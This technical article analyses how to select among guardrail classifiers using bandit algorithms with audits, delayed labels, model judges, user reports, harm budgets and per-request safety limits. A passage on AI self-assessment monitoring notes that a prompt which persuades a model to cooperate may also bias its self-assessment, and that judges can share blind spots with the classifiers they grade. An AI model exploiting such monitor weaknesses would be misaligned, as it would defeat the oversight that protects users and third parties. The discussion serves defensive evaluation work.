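Labels on blocked content alone are enough to rank candidates. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, show that any contextual bandit algorithm with a regret bound R(T) can solve apple-tasting problems with regret of at most 2R(T). One way to do this is to change the losses while preserving the differences between decisions. For a guardrail, this means subtracting λ from both losses on a harmful request:

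| Decision | Original loss: benign | Original loss: harmful | Adjusted loss: benign | Adjusted loss: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | 0 | 1 | −λ |
| Pass | 0 | λ | 0 | 0 |

A pass now has a loss of zero whatever its label, so the selector doesn't need that label. When all errors are weighted equally, the adjusted losses range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which accounts for the factor of 2.

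In the running example at λ = 10, Qwen blocks about 143 benign and 37 harmful items per 1,000 requests, giving an adjusted loss of −226. Gemma's is −204 and OLMo's is −136, so Qwen still comes first. The comparison assumes that all candidates receive the same mix of traffic, and chance differences in that mix make it much noisier. Qwen and Gemma each need about 72,000 requests for the gap between them to reach twice its standard error, compared with 16,000 with full labels.

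However, labels on blocked content cannot establish a candidate's harm rate. Gemma's blocks show that at least 46 requests in 1,000 are harmful, so Qwen, which catches 37, must miss at least 9. The blocks don't show how many harmful requests get past both. An operator can therefore minimise regret without knowing how much harm it is allowing, but it needs labels on passed content to enforce a harm limit.

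Missing labels can also create a feedback loop. Bechavod and colleagues point out that a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so rules fitted to its own records can be badly wrong about them. If a guardrail passes a certain kind of scam and reviewers see only what it blocks, its developers will get no examples of that scam for retraining. A crude solution is to always make the decision that reveals the label for about the first T^(2/3) of T rounds, and then settle on the best rule. For 100,000 requests, that would mean blocking roughly the first 2,150, which few operators would accept.

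### Auditing what passes

Reviewers can label passed content without blocking it. If they check each passed request with a fixed probability q, every miss they find stands for 1/q misses. With q at 2%, three misses in the audit suggest about 150 in total. The estimate is right on average, because each miss has a probability q of being found and then counts 1/q times. Its standard error here is nearly 90, though. When reviewers check blocked and passed content at different rates, the selector must weight each label by the inverse of its own rate, or the content they check more often will count for too much.

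Low audit rates increase the harm that a bad candidate does before the selector detects it. Suppose a bad candidate misses harmful content in 3% of its requests, and the selector needs 200 labelled requests to recognise that it is bad. If every request gets a label, about 6 harmful items get through before detection. At an audit rate of 5%, collecting 200 labels takes about 4,000 requests, and about 120 harmful items get through. At an audit rate of q, the number of requests and the number of harmful items are both about 1/q times what they would be with every request labelled.

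At an audit rate of q, a weaker candidate needs the same number of labels as before but 1/q times as many requests, so the logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling grows by a factor of 1/q. The bound that doesn't depend on the gaps grows only by a factor of √(1/q). At an audit rate of 5%, these factors are 20 and about 4.5.

When a candidate is under trial, it is better to review all of a few requests than a small share of many. An operator that can pay for 500 reviews could send the candidate 50,000 requests and review 1% of them, or send it 500 and review them all. Both provide 500 labels, but the second exposes people to a hundredth as many of the candidate's misses.

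### Labels that arrive late

Reviews take time, and incidents can take weeks to surface. Kher and colleagues give each label a random delay in their model, but their main regret theorem assumes no delay. For delayed labels, they cite earlier work by Wu and Wager (2022).

A simple argument using quantiles of the delay gives a rough idea of the cost. Let d_p be the number of requests within which a share p of the labels arrives, and suppose the selector ignores any label that takes longer. It then learns as if the audit rate were p. By the time it has sent a weak candidate enough requests to identify it, up to d_p more may follow before the labels arrive. Regret is then roughly at most

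(C/p) · Σₖ (log T)/Δₖ + d_p · Σₖ Δₖ

Because the argument works for any p, the operator can use the value that gives the smallest total. Suppose half the labels arrive within 1,000 requests and 90% within 20,000. With p = 0.9, the second term for OLMo alone is about 1,800 at λ = 10. With p = 0.5, the second term falls to about 90, while the first becomes 1.8 times as large. A long tail of slow labels therefore has a limited effect if enough labels arrive quickly.

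This argument holds only if the fast labels are representative, and for guardrails they often aren't. A user may complain about a false alarm within minutes, while a miss may come to light after a month. In the meantime, a permissive candidate looks better than it is. One of Kher and colleagues' motivating examples, predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has the same difficulty. The hospital can record a return on the day it happens, but must wait 30 days to know that a patient did not return. It could avoid the bias by waiting to use any labels from a group of patients until the period has ended for all of them. A guardrail operator has no natural deadline after which the lack of a report means that content was benign. Random audits avoid this problem as long as reviewers don't take longer over harmful items than over benign ones.

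### When a model supplies the labels

A model acting as judge can label every request quickly and cheaply. In October 2026, Anthropic described one such system, called self-assessment, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. The assessment takes little extra computing because the conversation is still in the model's working memory.

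On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between the two, so they leave out harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) describes one case, a customer who accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Any estimate of misses made before June and based on the older methods would therefore have been too low.

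The same article says that Anthropic trained the system on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the company removed all fraud examples from the training data in one experiment, self-assessment still caught 80% to 90% of fraud cases. This suggests that a judge can recognise kinds of harm missing from its training examples, but it doesn't rule out blind spots that come from the underlying model. O’Shei (2026) notes in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that has persuaded a model to cooperate may also affect that model's assessment of the conversation. A separate moderation model picks up less of the context, but the prompt hasn't already persuaded it to cooperate.

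For a selector, the problem is worst when the judge tends to miss the same harmful items as one of the candidates. Suppose that a judge's reported rates hold against the true labels, and that it labels the passed content in the running example while people review the blocked content. Per 1,000 requests, Qwen misses about 13 harmful items. The judge finds 10 of them and wrongly labels 8 benign items as harmful. Now suppose that the judge finds only half of OLMo's misses, because it and OLMo learned from similar data. At λ = 10, the measured loss is 0.314 for OLMo and 0.326 for Qwen, but the true losses are 0.364 and 0.274. The selector will converge on OLMo, the worse classifier, and collecting more of these labels will reinforce the error.

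The bias can get worse if the judge also labels blocked content. When Qwen correctly blocks harmful content that both OLMo and the judge miss, the judge records a false alarm against Qwen.

An operator can avoid this bias by using the judge to decide which items people should review. Suppose 10,000 passed requests contain 100 misses, and a judge flags 78 of the misses and 99 benign requests. If reviewers check 275 requests at random, their estimate of the total number of misses has a standard error of about 59. If they instead check 30% of the flagged requests and 2.25% of the rest, and weight each by the inverse of its audit probability, the standard error falls to about 34 for the same workload. About four-fifths of the reviews still go to requests the judge did not flag, because misses are hard to find there.

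### Learning from user reports

User reports are cheaper than audits but sparse and sometimes wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for improving a single guardrail from such reports without retraining it. A language model turns reported errors into general written rules, such as one allowing people in confidential jobs to share public information. When a new request resembles the cases behind a rule, the system can add the rule to the guardrail's prompt. Where similar cases have received different labels, it also writes narrower rules for each label.

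A rule based on one report may be wrong, so LiSA tracks how often later reports support or contradict each general rule. With s supporting and c contradicting reports, it models the rule's accuracy as Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). LiSA uses the rule only if a low quantile of this distribution exceeds a threshold, whereas Thompson sampling would use a random draw from the distribution. With no contradicting reports, the 10% quantile is about 0.32 for a rule with one supporting report and about 0.90 for a rule with twenty. The operator can set a higher threshold for rules that allow content than for rules that block it.

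Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful actions by AI agents. The table shows average F1 scores on the final day, with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the guardrail.

| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports have the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank (general rules only) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
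| LiSA without the confidence test | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | **0.962** | **0.917** |

When the reports were correct, the confidence test barely changed the average, and most of LiSA's advantage over ReasoningBank came from the narrower rules. When some labels were wrong, most of the advantage came from the test. A version that tested each rule's observed accuracy but ignored the number of reports behind it scored only 0.883.

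At the end of each simulated day, the system received reports about requests it had misclassified, but the simulation didn't account for misses being harder to notice than false alarms. Live users would mostly report false alarms, so the system would collect plenty of evidence for allowing more content and little for blocking more. A confidence test can't correct that imbalance, because the evidence against allowing more content would be in the reports that users didn't file.

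## Harm as a price and harm as a total budget

Once an operator has enough reliable labels to estimate each candidate's error rates, it still has to decide how the selector should weigh harm against convenience. It can put a price on each miss, as Hu's cost formula does with λ, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the combined loss. Or it can limit the total number of misses and let through as many benign requests as possible within that limit.

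### How a high price weakens the guarantee

The standard regret bounds assume that every loss lies between 0 and 1, but with a miss cost of λ, the loss on a request is 0, 1 or λ. Dividing all losses by λ brings them back into the standard range, and multiplying the resulting regret by λ restores the original units. The bound that doesn't depend on the gaps therefore becomes λ times as large:

Regret(T) ≤ C · λ · √(K · T · log T)

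The bound that depends on the gaps can grow faster. Dividing the losses by λ also divides the gaps by λ, and the number of requests needed to identify a weaker candidate grows with the inverse square of its gap. *UCB-min* (Izri, Groz and Maniu, 2026) gives a bound for the confidence-bound rule UCB1 of 8b²(log T)/Δ for each weaker candidate, plus a small constant, where b is the range of the rewards. Here b is λ, so for the same gap the bound is λ² times as large. If the candidates have different miss rates, a very high λ also widens the gaps, and the bound's growth slows until it is roughly proportional to λ.

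Suppose the operator in the running example sets λ to 50 and expects a million requests. Gemma is then the best candidate, with a loss of 0.446 per request. Qwen's gap is 0.350 and OLMo's is 1.000.

| Quantity at λ = 50 | Over 1,000,000 requests | Per request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own loss | 446,000 | 0.446 |
| Regret from always using OLMo | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| λ · √(KT log T), ignoring the constant | 322,000 | 0.32 |
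| UCB1 bound using the gaps | 1,066,000 | 1.07 |
| Variance-aware bound using the gaps | 49,000 | 0.05 |

A regret of 0.32 per request would raise the average loss 72% above Gemma's. A selector could send 92% of its traffic to Qwen and still stay within that figure. The figure also leaves out the bound's constant, so the actual guarantee is weaker. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves a bound of this type with explicit constants, and its main term is √28 times as large, or about 1.7 million. That is well above the regret from using the worst candidate every time, which the UCB1 bound also exceeds. The real selector may do far better, but neither bound guarantees that it will.

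If we again ignore the constant, the upper bound on regret per request falls to a tenth of Gemma's loss after about 68 million requests.

### Taking account of how rare misses are

UCB1 allows for the possibility that losses vary as much as their range permits. In the running example they vary much less, because a loss of 50 occurs in only about 1.3% of Qwen's requests. A variance-aware rule, UCB-V, estimates each candidate's variance σ² from its record and uses a smaller exploration bonus when the variance is low. Its bound, as Izri and colleagues state it, is

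Regret(T) ≤ 10 · Σₖ (σₖ²/Δₖ + 2λ) · log T

At λ = 50, the variance of the loss is about 32 for Qwen and 66 for OLMo. A loss with the same range could have a variance as high as 625, so the variance-aware bound is about a twentieth of the UCB1 bound.

The bound includes the 2λ term because the variance has to be estimated. *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) calls this a small penalty, but in the example it accounts for more than half of the bound. Some extra allowance that depends on λ is still useful, because Qwen has about a 27% chance of showing no misses in its first 100 labelled requests, which would make its observed variance close to zero. Without the allowance, the selector would treat that clean record as strong evidence that Qwen rarely misses.

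The extra allowance makes UCB-V's bonus larger than UCB1's while data are scarce. With Qwen's true variance and a million requests, UCB-V's bonus becomes smaller after about 120 labels. Izri and colleagues therefore calculate both bonuses for every option and use the smaller one. They prove that this combination matches the better of the two bounds for each option, up to a constant, if the exploration constant is large enough. Their experiments use a smaller exploration constant, which has a weaker guarantee.

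A rule with low average regret can still have some very bad runs. *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), which gave the first analysis of these variance-aware rules, warns that they might not suit a risk-averse decision maker, because the chance of regret far above the average falls only polynomially, much more slowly than exponentially. This applies to confidence-bound rules in general, unless the best option's payoff is always higher than the second-best option's average. Gemma doesn't meet that condition, since it sometimes misses a harmful request and incurs a loss of 50.

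### Arguments for and against a price

To put a price on misses, the operator must state how much inconvenience it would accept to prevent one. Everyone involved can then see and dispute that number. The selector has a single objective, so it can use existing algorithms and settle on one best candidate. Izri and colleagues consider such weighting suitable when the desired trade-off is known in advance.

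The operator can also set higher prices for worse kinds of harm, but the highest price then determines the range of the losses. If one rare category has a price of 10,000, the 2λ term alone adds about 2.8 million to the variance-aware bound for each weaker candidate, so the guarantee becomes useless for the harms that worry the operator most.

A deeper objection is that a price sets no limit on how many misses can be traded for fewer false alarms. At λ = 50, the selector chooses a candidate that causes 1,000 more misses if it avoids more than 50,000 false alarms. This may be reasonable when a miss means someone reads an offensive joke, but it is harder to defend when a miss helps someone commit fraud against a third party.

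Sublinear regret also does not cap the number of misses. If all the regret allowed by λ · √(KT log T) came from using Qwen instead of Gemma, there would be about 8,600 extra misses over one million requests and 17,900 over four million. The total would roughly double even though the rate per request roughly halved. Using only Gemma would still miss about 3,750 harmful requests in the first million.

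Raising the price doesn't remove the need for trials either. As λ grows, the gap between OLMo and Gemma, divided by λ, approaches 0.0233, the difference in their misses per request. At that gap, UCB1's bound still allows about 200,000 of the million requests to go to OLMo, and the variance-aware bound about 19,000. A high price favors Gemma once the miss rates are known, but the selector has to estimate those rates by letting OLMo make decisions.

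### A fixed budget of misses

With a total budget, the operator no longer has to set a price on harm. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies bandit problems in which each choice earns a reward and uses up limited resources. One example is a shop that tests different prices while its stock runs down. The process stops when the use of any resource exceeds its budget, and the aim is to earn as much as possible before then.

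For a guardrail, the reward can be a benign request let through, and the resource can be misses. A candidate's harm rate, ν, is its expected number of misses per request, or prevalence times its miss rate. The harm limit, τ, is the highest harm rate the operator tolerates, and a candidate above it is unsafe. Over T requests, this gives a budget of B = τT misses. With τ at 0.01 and a million requests, the budget is 10,000 misses. Once the selector has used up the budget, it must block every request, which causes no misses but lets no benign requests through.

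If the true rates were known, the best fixed mix would solve a small linear program. Let pₖ be the share of traffic sent to candidate k and rₖ the benign requests it lets through per request:

Maximise Σₖ pₖ · rₖ, subject to Σₖ pₖ · νₖ ≤ τ and Σₖ pₖ = 1

| Candidate | Benign requests let through per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 | Within the limit of 10? | Share in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
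| Gemma-2-9B | 692 | 3.8 | Yes | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 807 | 13.1 | No | 67% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 857 | 27.1 | No | 0% |

The best mix lets through about 769 benign requests per 1,000, compared with 692 for Gemma alone, and causes exactly 10 misses. Gemma's low harm rate leaves room in the budget to send some requests to Qwen. Combining Gemma with OLMo instead would let through only 736, because OLMo uses up the budget faster.

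This budget implies a price of 12.4 benign requests per miss, because moving a request from Gemma to Qwen lets through 0.115 more benign requests and causes 0.0093 more misses on average. This price is also the value of λ at which the two candidates have equal loss. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) describes the connection between the price and the budget as a game in which one player chooses an option and the other chooses which resource's use to penalize. At equilibrium, the first player's choices solve the linear program.

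A fixed price of 12.4 can't replace the budget, though. At that price, every mix of Gemma and Qwen scores the same, so the selector won't necessarily choose the 67–33 split. At a slightly lower price it would use only Qwen and exceed the budget, and at a slightly higher price it would use only Gemma.

### Learning within the budget

Since the selector doesn't know the rates, it has to learn them while using up the budget. One of Badanidiyuru and colleagues' algorithms gives each resource a weight and adjusts it as the algorithm runs. For each option, it takes an upper confidence bound on the reward and a lower confidence bound on consumption, then picks the option with the highest ratio of estimated reward to weighted consumption. This encourages exploration, but for a guardrail it means that the less evidence the selector has about a candidate, the lower the harm rate it assigns to that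 candidate.

With m options and a best achievable total reward of OPT, the regret is on the order of

√(m · OPT) + OPT · √(m/B)

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The proof uses options with identical rewards, one of which consumes slightly less of the resource than the others. For a guardrail, this corresponds to finding the candidate with a slightly lower harm rate, which is hard because misses are rare.

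In the running example, OPT is about 769,000 and the expression is about 15,000, or 2% of OPT. Logarithmic factors and constants would increase this. The budget matters more than the number of requests. With 10,000 requests and 100 permitted misses, the second term alone is 17% of OPT.

Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, also allow a soft version, in which the selector may exceed the limit but the average excess must shrink over time. For each request, their algorithm solves an optimisation problem like the one above, using optimistic estimates of both reward and consumption, and draws a candidate from the resulting mix. They measure the average shortfall in reward separately from the average excess over the limit, and both shrink roughly as √(m/T), apart from logarithmic factors.

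For a million requests, a failure probability of 5% and all unspecified constants set to one, that general bound permits an average excess of 0.0073 misses per request, so the total could reach about 17,300 instead of 10,000. Agrawal and Devanur give a tighter analysis for ordinary resource budgets, where the confidence bounds tighten when consumption is low. They also enforce a hard limit by planning for a smaller budget than the real one. Under the same assumptions, the selector would plan for about 8,500 misses and hold 1,500 in reserve. Qwen's share would fall from 67% to 51%, and about 18 fewer benign requests per 1,000 would get through.

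These guarantees assume that the algorithm observes its use of each resource after every decision, but a guardrail operator can only estimate total misses from audits. If the operator audits 2% of passed requests and the true total is 10,000 misses, the estimate has a standard error of about 700. The reserve has to cover this uncertainty and any misses discovered late.

### Using an unsafe candidate on purpose

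Chen and colleagues object to total budgets even when the learner knows every option's reward and harm rates. In their example, one option earns a reward of 1/2 and causes no harm, while the other earns a reward of 1 and causes harm every time. If the average harm over T rounds may not exceed τ, the best policy uses the harmful option for τT rounds and the harmless one for the rest. With τ at 0.01 and a million rounds, this policy causes harm 10,000 times to gain 5,000 more units of reward than the harmless option alone would earn.

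A learning algorithm with sublinear regret against this policy has to use the harmful option about as often as the policy does. If it used the option half as often, it would lose τT/4 in reward, and its regret would be linear. Better information doesn't reduce the harm, because the policy that the algorithm is learning to imitate also causes it.

The running example is a milder case of the same structure. The best mix sends 67% of traffic to Qwen, whose harm rate of 0.013 is over the limit, and this share doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. The budget also doesn't restrict when each classifier is used, so the selector could use Qwen for the first 672,000 requests, causing about 8,800 of the 10,000 permitted misses, and then switch to Gemma.

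Chen and colleagues mainly compare the problem to clinical trials. A trial that gives some patients an ineffective placebo and others an effective but harmful dose may keep average side effects within a limit, but the acceptable average doesn't help the patients who receive the harmful dose. Chen and colleagues therefore count each use of an unsafe option against the algorithm, whatever reward it earns, which leads to limits on the harm from each request instead of on total harm.

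Whether this objection applies to a guardrail depends on what the harm limit represents. If it is the total damage an operator is prepared to cause, such as a volume of spam, then Gemma's low harm rate makes up for Qwen's excess. If it is a minimum standard of protection for each potential victim, Gemma's low rate doesn't make up for Qwen's excess, because it protects different people. Drawing the candidate at random for every request spreads the risk more evenly than using Qwen first, but Qwen still decides most requests.

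### Limits on the harm that actually occurs

All these limits concern expected harm, so actual harm can exceed them by chance. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) instead limits the actual harm from each decision. In its model, the learner sees features of a case and chooses an action between 0 and 1, such as a drug dose. A higher dose increases the reward, the harm and the random variation in both. The harm must stay below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ.

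Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. For each dose, it adds a margin for random variation to the highest plausible average cost, and it allows the dose only if the sum stays within the limit. With linear models of reward and cost and d features, regret grows on the order of d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their experiments, a method that constrained only the expected cost exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on where the limit was set, while the new method exceeded it in 0.02%.

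The regret bound compares the algorithm with the best policy that obeys the same strict rule, so it doesn't count the reward lost by following that rule. The method relies on a continuous dose whose effect on reward and cost has a known form. A blocking threshold resembles such a dose in some ways, but a choice among separate classifiers does not.

On a single guardrail request, requiring no miss with probability 1 − δ is the same as setting a harm limit of δ, because there is either a miss or no miss. The two requirements differ over a longer period, such as a day. If the best mix in the running example handles 10,000 requests a day, it causes 100 misses on average, but more than 100 on about 47% of days. To stay at or below 100 on 95% of days, the operator would have to lower the average harm rate to about 0.0085. That would reduce Qwen's share to about 51%, even if the operator knew every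 error rate exactly.

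## Limits on how often an unsafe candidate is used

Chen and colleagues, who object to budgets for total misses, assess each request separately. Their selector looks for the best safe candidate, which is the one with the highest expected reward among those whose harm rate is within the limit. Each request that it sends to candidate k adds this much to its regret:

max(μ* − μₖ, νₖ − τ)

Here μₖ is candidate k's expected reward per request, and μ* is that of the best safe candidate. The first term is the reward lost by not using the best safe candidate, and the second is the amount by which candidate k exceeds the harm limit. Only the larger term counts. If an unsafe candidate has a higher expected reward than the best safe one, the first term is negative and is ignored, so extra reward never offsets excess harm. Staying well below the limit on one request does not offset exceeding it on the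 next.

In the running example, with benign requests let through as the reward and a harm limit of 0.01 as before, Gemma is the only safe candidate. Every use of Qwen adds 0.003 to the regret and every use of OLMo adds 0.017, although both let through more benign requests than Gemma. The best mix under a total budget, which sends two-thirds of traffic to Qwen, now has regret that grows linearly with traffic, by about 2,050 per million requests.

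The formula gives equal weight to blocking a benign request and missing a harmful one. An operator could multiply the excess harm by a weight for misses, but this would not change which candidates are safe or how the selector chooses. The number of requests sent to unsafe candidates is easier to interpret than the excess harm. If every candidate might be unsafe, the operator can add an option that blocks every request.

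### The doubly optimistic rule

For each request, Chen and colleagues' selector does the following:

1. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate's harm rate and an upper confidence bound on its reward.
2. It keeps every candidate whose lower bound on harm is within the limit.
3. Among these, it uses the one with the highest upper bound on reward.

The rule is optimistic about both reward and harm. It excludes a candidate only when the evidence shows that the candidate is unsafe.

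The bounds rely on the KL divergence between two rates:

d(a‖b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The divergence d(a‖b) is the average strength of the evidence that one observation provides against a rate of b when the true rate is a. After n labelled requests, the lower bound on harm is the smallest rate q for which n · d(observed rate‖q) is at most log t, where t is the number of the current request. The version in the proofs adds a smaller term to log t.

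Suppose each candidate in the running example has handled 1,000 labelled requests, and OLMo has missed 27 harmful ones, Qwen 13 and Gemma four. The lower bounds on their harm rates are then about 0.011 for OLMo, 0.003 for Qwen and 0.0002 for Gemma. The selector excludes OLMo because its lower bound is above the limit of 0.01. It keeps Qwen, although Qwen's observed harm rate is above the limit, because a candidate exactly at the limit would miss 10 on average and could easily miss 13. Qwen has let through more benign requests than Gemma, so the selector uses Qwen for the next request.

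### Thompson sampling versions

One version changes only the last step. After using a confidence bound to exclude unsafe candidates, the selector draws a reward for each remaining candidate from that candidate's current posterior distribution and uses the candidate with the highest draw. Chen and colleagues prove bounds with the same leading terms for this version as for the original rule.

A selector can treat harm the same way, by drawing a harm rate for each candidate and keeping those whose draw is within the limit, but regret then grows linearly if the best safe candidate's harm rate is exactly at the limit. The posterior distribution for that rate narrows around the limit as labels accumulate, but about half of the draws still fall above it, so the selector keeps rejecting its best option. Ordinary Thompson sampling doesn't have this problem because it compares the draws with each other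 instead of with a fixed limit.

If the operator had set the limit at 0.01305, exactly Qwen's harm rate, Qwen would be the best safe candidate. A selector that sampled harm rates would reject it about half the time and mostly fall back on Gemma. That would block about 57,000 more benign requests per million. This failure mainly causes false alarms, because the selector still learns to reject candidates clearly over the limit.

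Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with three options. Regret grew linearly when the best safe option was at the limit, and sublinearly when it was some way below. They also raised the limit slightly for uncertain options, in proportion to the spread of the belief. Some increases helped, but larger ones brought back linear regret. They describe these results as preliminary.

The solution is to replace the random draw with a low percentile of the belief about harm, and to lower that percentile as requests accumulate. The best safe candidate then nearly always remains eligible, even at the limit. For technical reasons, the bound for this version allows up to 1.5 times as many uses of a candidate that is unsafe but earns a high reward. In the simulations, a simpler schedule using the percentile 1/(t + 1) had lower average regret than the one in the proof, but a few runs were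 far worse than the rest.

Random draws can also work if the selector combines them differently. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) studies choices from a continuous range, such as mixtures of drugs, where reward and harm are linear functions of the choice. The method draws a random vector, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from the harm estimate. A draw that makes an option look more rewarding also makes it look less harmful, so the best option has a constant chance of looking both safe and better than it is. One version makes a number of draws that grows with log T and follows the most favourable one. Its regret and its total excess over the limit both grow roughly like √T, even if no safe option is known at the start. For a short list of classifiers, the percentile rule is simpler and has a stronger bound.

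### How many unsafe uses the bounds allow

For the original rule, the expected number of requests sent to candidate k is at most about

(log T) / max(d(μₖ‖μ*), d(νₖ‖τ))

plus terms that grow more slowly with T. The first divergence counts only if the candidate earns less than the best safe one, and the second only if it is unsafe. Multiplying each candidate's uses by its regret per use and adding up the results gives a logarithmic bound on regret. Adding up the uses of unsafe candidates alone gives a logarithmic bound on unsafe uses.

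The proof has two parts. An unsafe candidate's lower bound on harm rises towards its true harm rate as labels accumulate, so the selector excludes it after roughly (log T)/d(νₖ‖τ) uses. The best safe candidate's lower bound rarely goes above the limit, so that candidate is almost always available, and when it is, the standard confidence-bound argument bounds how often the selector uses candidates with lower rewards. The selector can stop using a candidate that is both unsafe and less rewarding for either reason, and the one that is easier to detect determines how long the candidate stays in use.

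No selector can do much better if it has to perform well whatever the true rates are. If Qwen's harm rate were exactly 0.01, Qwen would be the best safe candidate, and a good selector would have to use it for almost all requests. The selector therefore needs strong evidence that Qwen's harm rate is above 0.01 before abandoning it. Each labelled use adds d(0.01305‖0.01), or about 0.00043, to that evidence on average, and the total has to reach about log T. Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound with the same form as the upper one, except that it adds the two divergences instead of taking the larger. The two bounds match for a candidate that is unsafe but more rewarding, and differ by at most a factor of two for one that is both unsafe and less rewarding. The lower bound assumes that reward and harm are independent, which isn't quite true of a guardrail, because a request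 that passes is either benign or a miss.

The problem is harder when the selector must find the best option within a continuous range. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) prove in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* that, in the linear setting, every method faces some problem on which its regret or its total excess harm grows at least on the order of √T, even though the alternatives are clearly worse or clearly unsafe. A selector that also tuned blocking thresholds might face a similar difficulty.

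### Unsafe uses in the running example

The table shows the leading term calculated from Hu's error rates, with 5% prevalence, a harm limit of 0.01 and a million requests (log T = 13.8), assuming reviewers find every miss immediately. The first row is for a broken classifier that blocks nothing.

| Candidate | Harm rate | d(ν‖τ) | Unsafe uses | Misses | Extra misses compared with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
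| Blocks nothing | 0.05000 | 0.0413 | 330 | 17 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.02705 | 0.0100 | 1,400 | 37 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01305 | 0.00043 | 32,000 | 420 | 300 |

Qwen is safer than OLMo but causes more than ten times as many misses, because its harm rate is so close to the limit that the selector takes much longer to rule it out. The broken classifier does the least harm because the selector rules it out quickly. Near the limit, d(ν‖τ) is roughly (ν − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)), so halving a candidate's excess over the limit quadruples the number of times it is used and doubles the total excess harm.

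The selector would need about 1.1 million uses to exclude a candidate with a harm rate of 0.0105, so it might never do so within the horizon. Over a million requests, that candidate would cause about 10,500 misses, only 500 more than a candidate exactly at the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore consider regret a more reasonable measure than the number of unsafe uses, which can become very large when a candidate exceeds the limit by too little to detect.

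With OLMo, Qwen and Gemma as the candidates, the selector would let through about 4,080 harmful requests, compared with 3,750 for Gemma alone and 10,000 for the best mix under the total budget. However, it would end up using Gemma almost all the time, so it would lose most of that mix's advantage in benign requests.

Most of the unsafe uses come at the start. If misses arrived exactly at their expected rates, nearly all of the first 24,000 requests would go to OLMo and then Qwen, because both let through more benign content than Gemma. Unsafe uses would then become rare but never stop, because the confidence bounds widen slightly as log t grows and the selector has to check the excluded candidates again. Qwen would handle about 5,400 more requests between request 100,000 and request 1,000,000.

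These are estimates of typical behaviour, not guarantees. The confidence bounds in the proof use log t + 3 log log t, which would raise Qwen's total to about 51,000 uses and 660 misses. Another term in the bound contains the inverse cube of the gap. The inverse cube is about 35 million for Qwen, so the full bound gives no guarantee for a run of a million requests. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on regret that doesn't depend on the gaps. In the example it is about 34,000, while always using OLMo would give a regret of 17,000.

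Incomplete labels make a much larger difference. A blocked request can't be a miss, so reviewers need to check only what passes, but ruling out Qwen would still take about 26,000 reviews. At an audit rate of 1%, that many reviews would take about 3.2 million requests, so the selector would not rule out Qwen within the horizon. Ruling out OLMo would take about 138,000 requests, with 3,700 misses. Qwen would handle most of the remaining requests and miss about 11,000 more. The total of roughly 15,000 misses is four times Gemma's and well above the 10,000 that a candidate at the limit would cause. An operator with so few labels would be better off using only Gemma.

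### Simulations

Chen and colleagues compared their confidence-bound rule with Agrawal and Devanur's algorithm and an earlier form of the method in Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett's *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024). Both of these methods choose a mix of options for each request and require only that the mix's average harm stay within the limit. Even when it applies to every request, a limit on the mix's average harm permits the same mix of Qwen and Gemma as the total budget does.

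In one simulation, the options had harm rates of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with a limit of 0.5. The option at the limit and the unsafe option both had a reward of 0.6, and the others earned less. The best policy was to use the option at the limit every time, so including the unsafe option in a mix offered no advantage. Over 50,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, the mixing methods still used the unsafe option at least 8,000 times, compared with about 550 for the new rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because searching over all possible mixes requires much more exploration. The leading term of their bound gives 537 unsafe uses for these settings, close to the simulated result. This is some support for using that term in the running example, though a harm rate of 0.6 is far from the rates of real guardrails.

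Lowering the reward of the option at the limit to 0.5 made an even mix of its two neighbours just as good. Chance then determined which policy the mixing methods settled on, and their average number of unsafe uses grew linearly.

A second set of simulations used response and infection rates from a trial of five doses of an arthritis drug. With the infection rate limited to 21%, 75 mg was the best safe dose, while 25 mg and 300 mg were unsafe. Over 50,000 simulated patients, all three versions of the rule kept unsafe uses below the leading term of the bound, about 880. The two versions that used Thompson sampling did better than the one that used only confidence bounds, and the version that used percentiles of the belief about harm did best. Chen and colleagues caution that the simulated outcomes fit the assumptions of the Bayesian methods unusually well.

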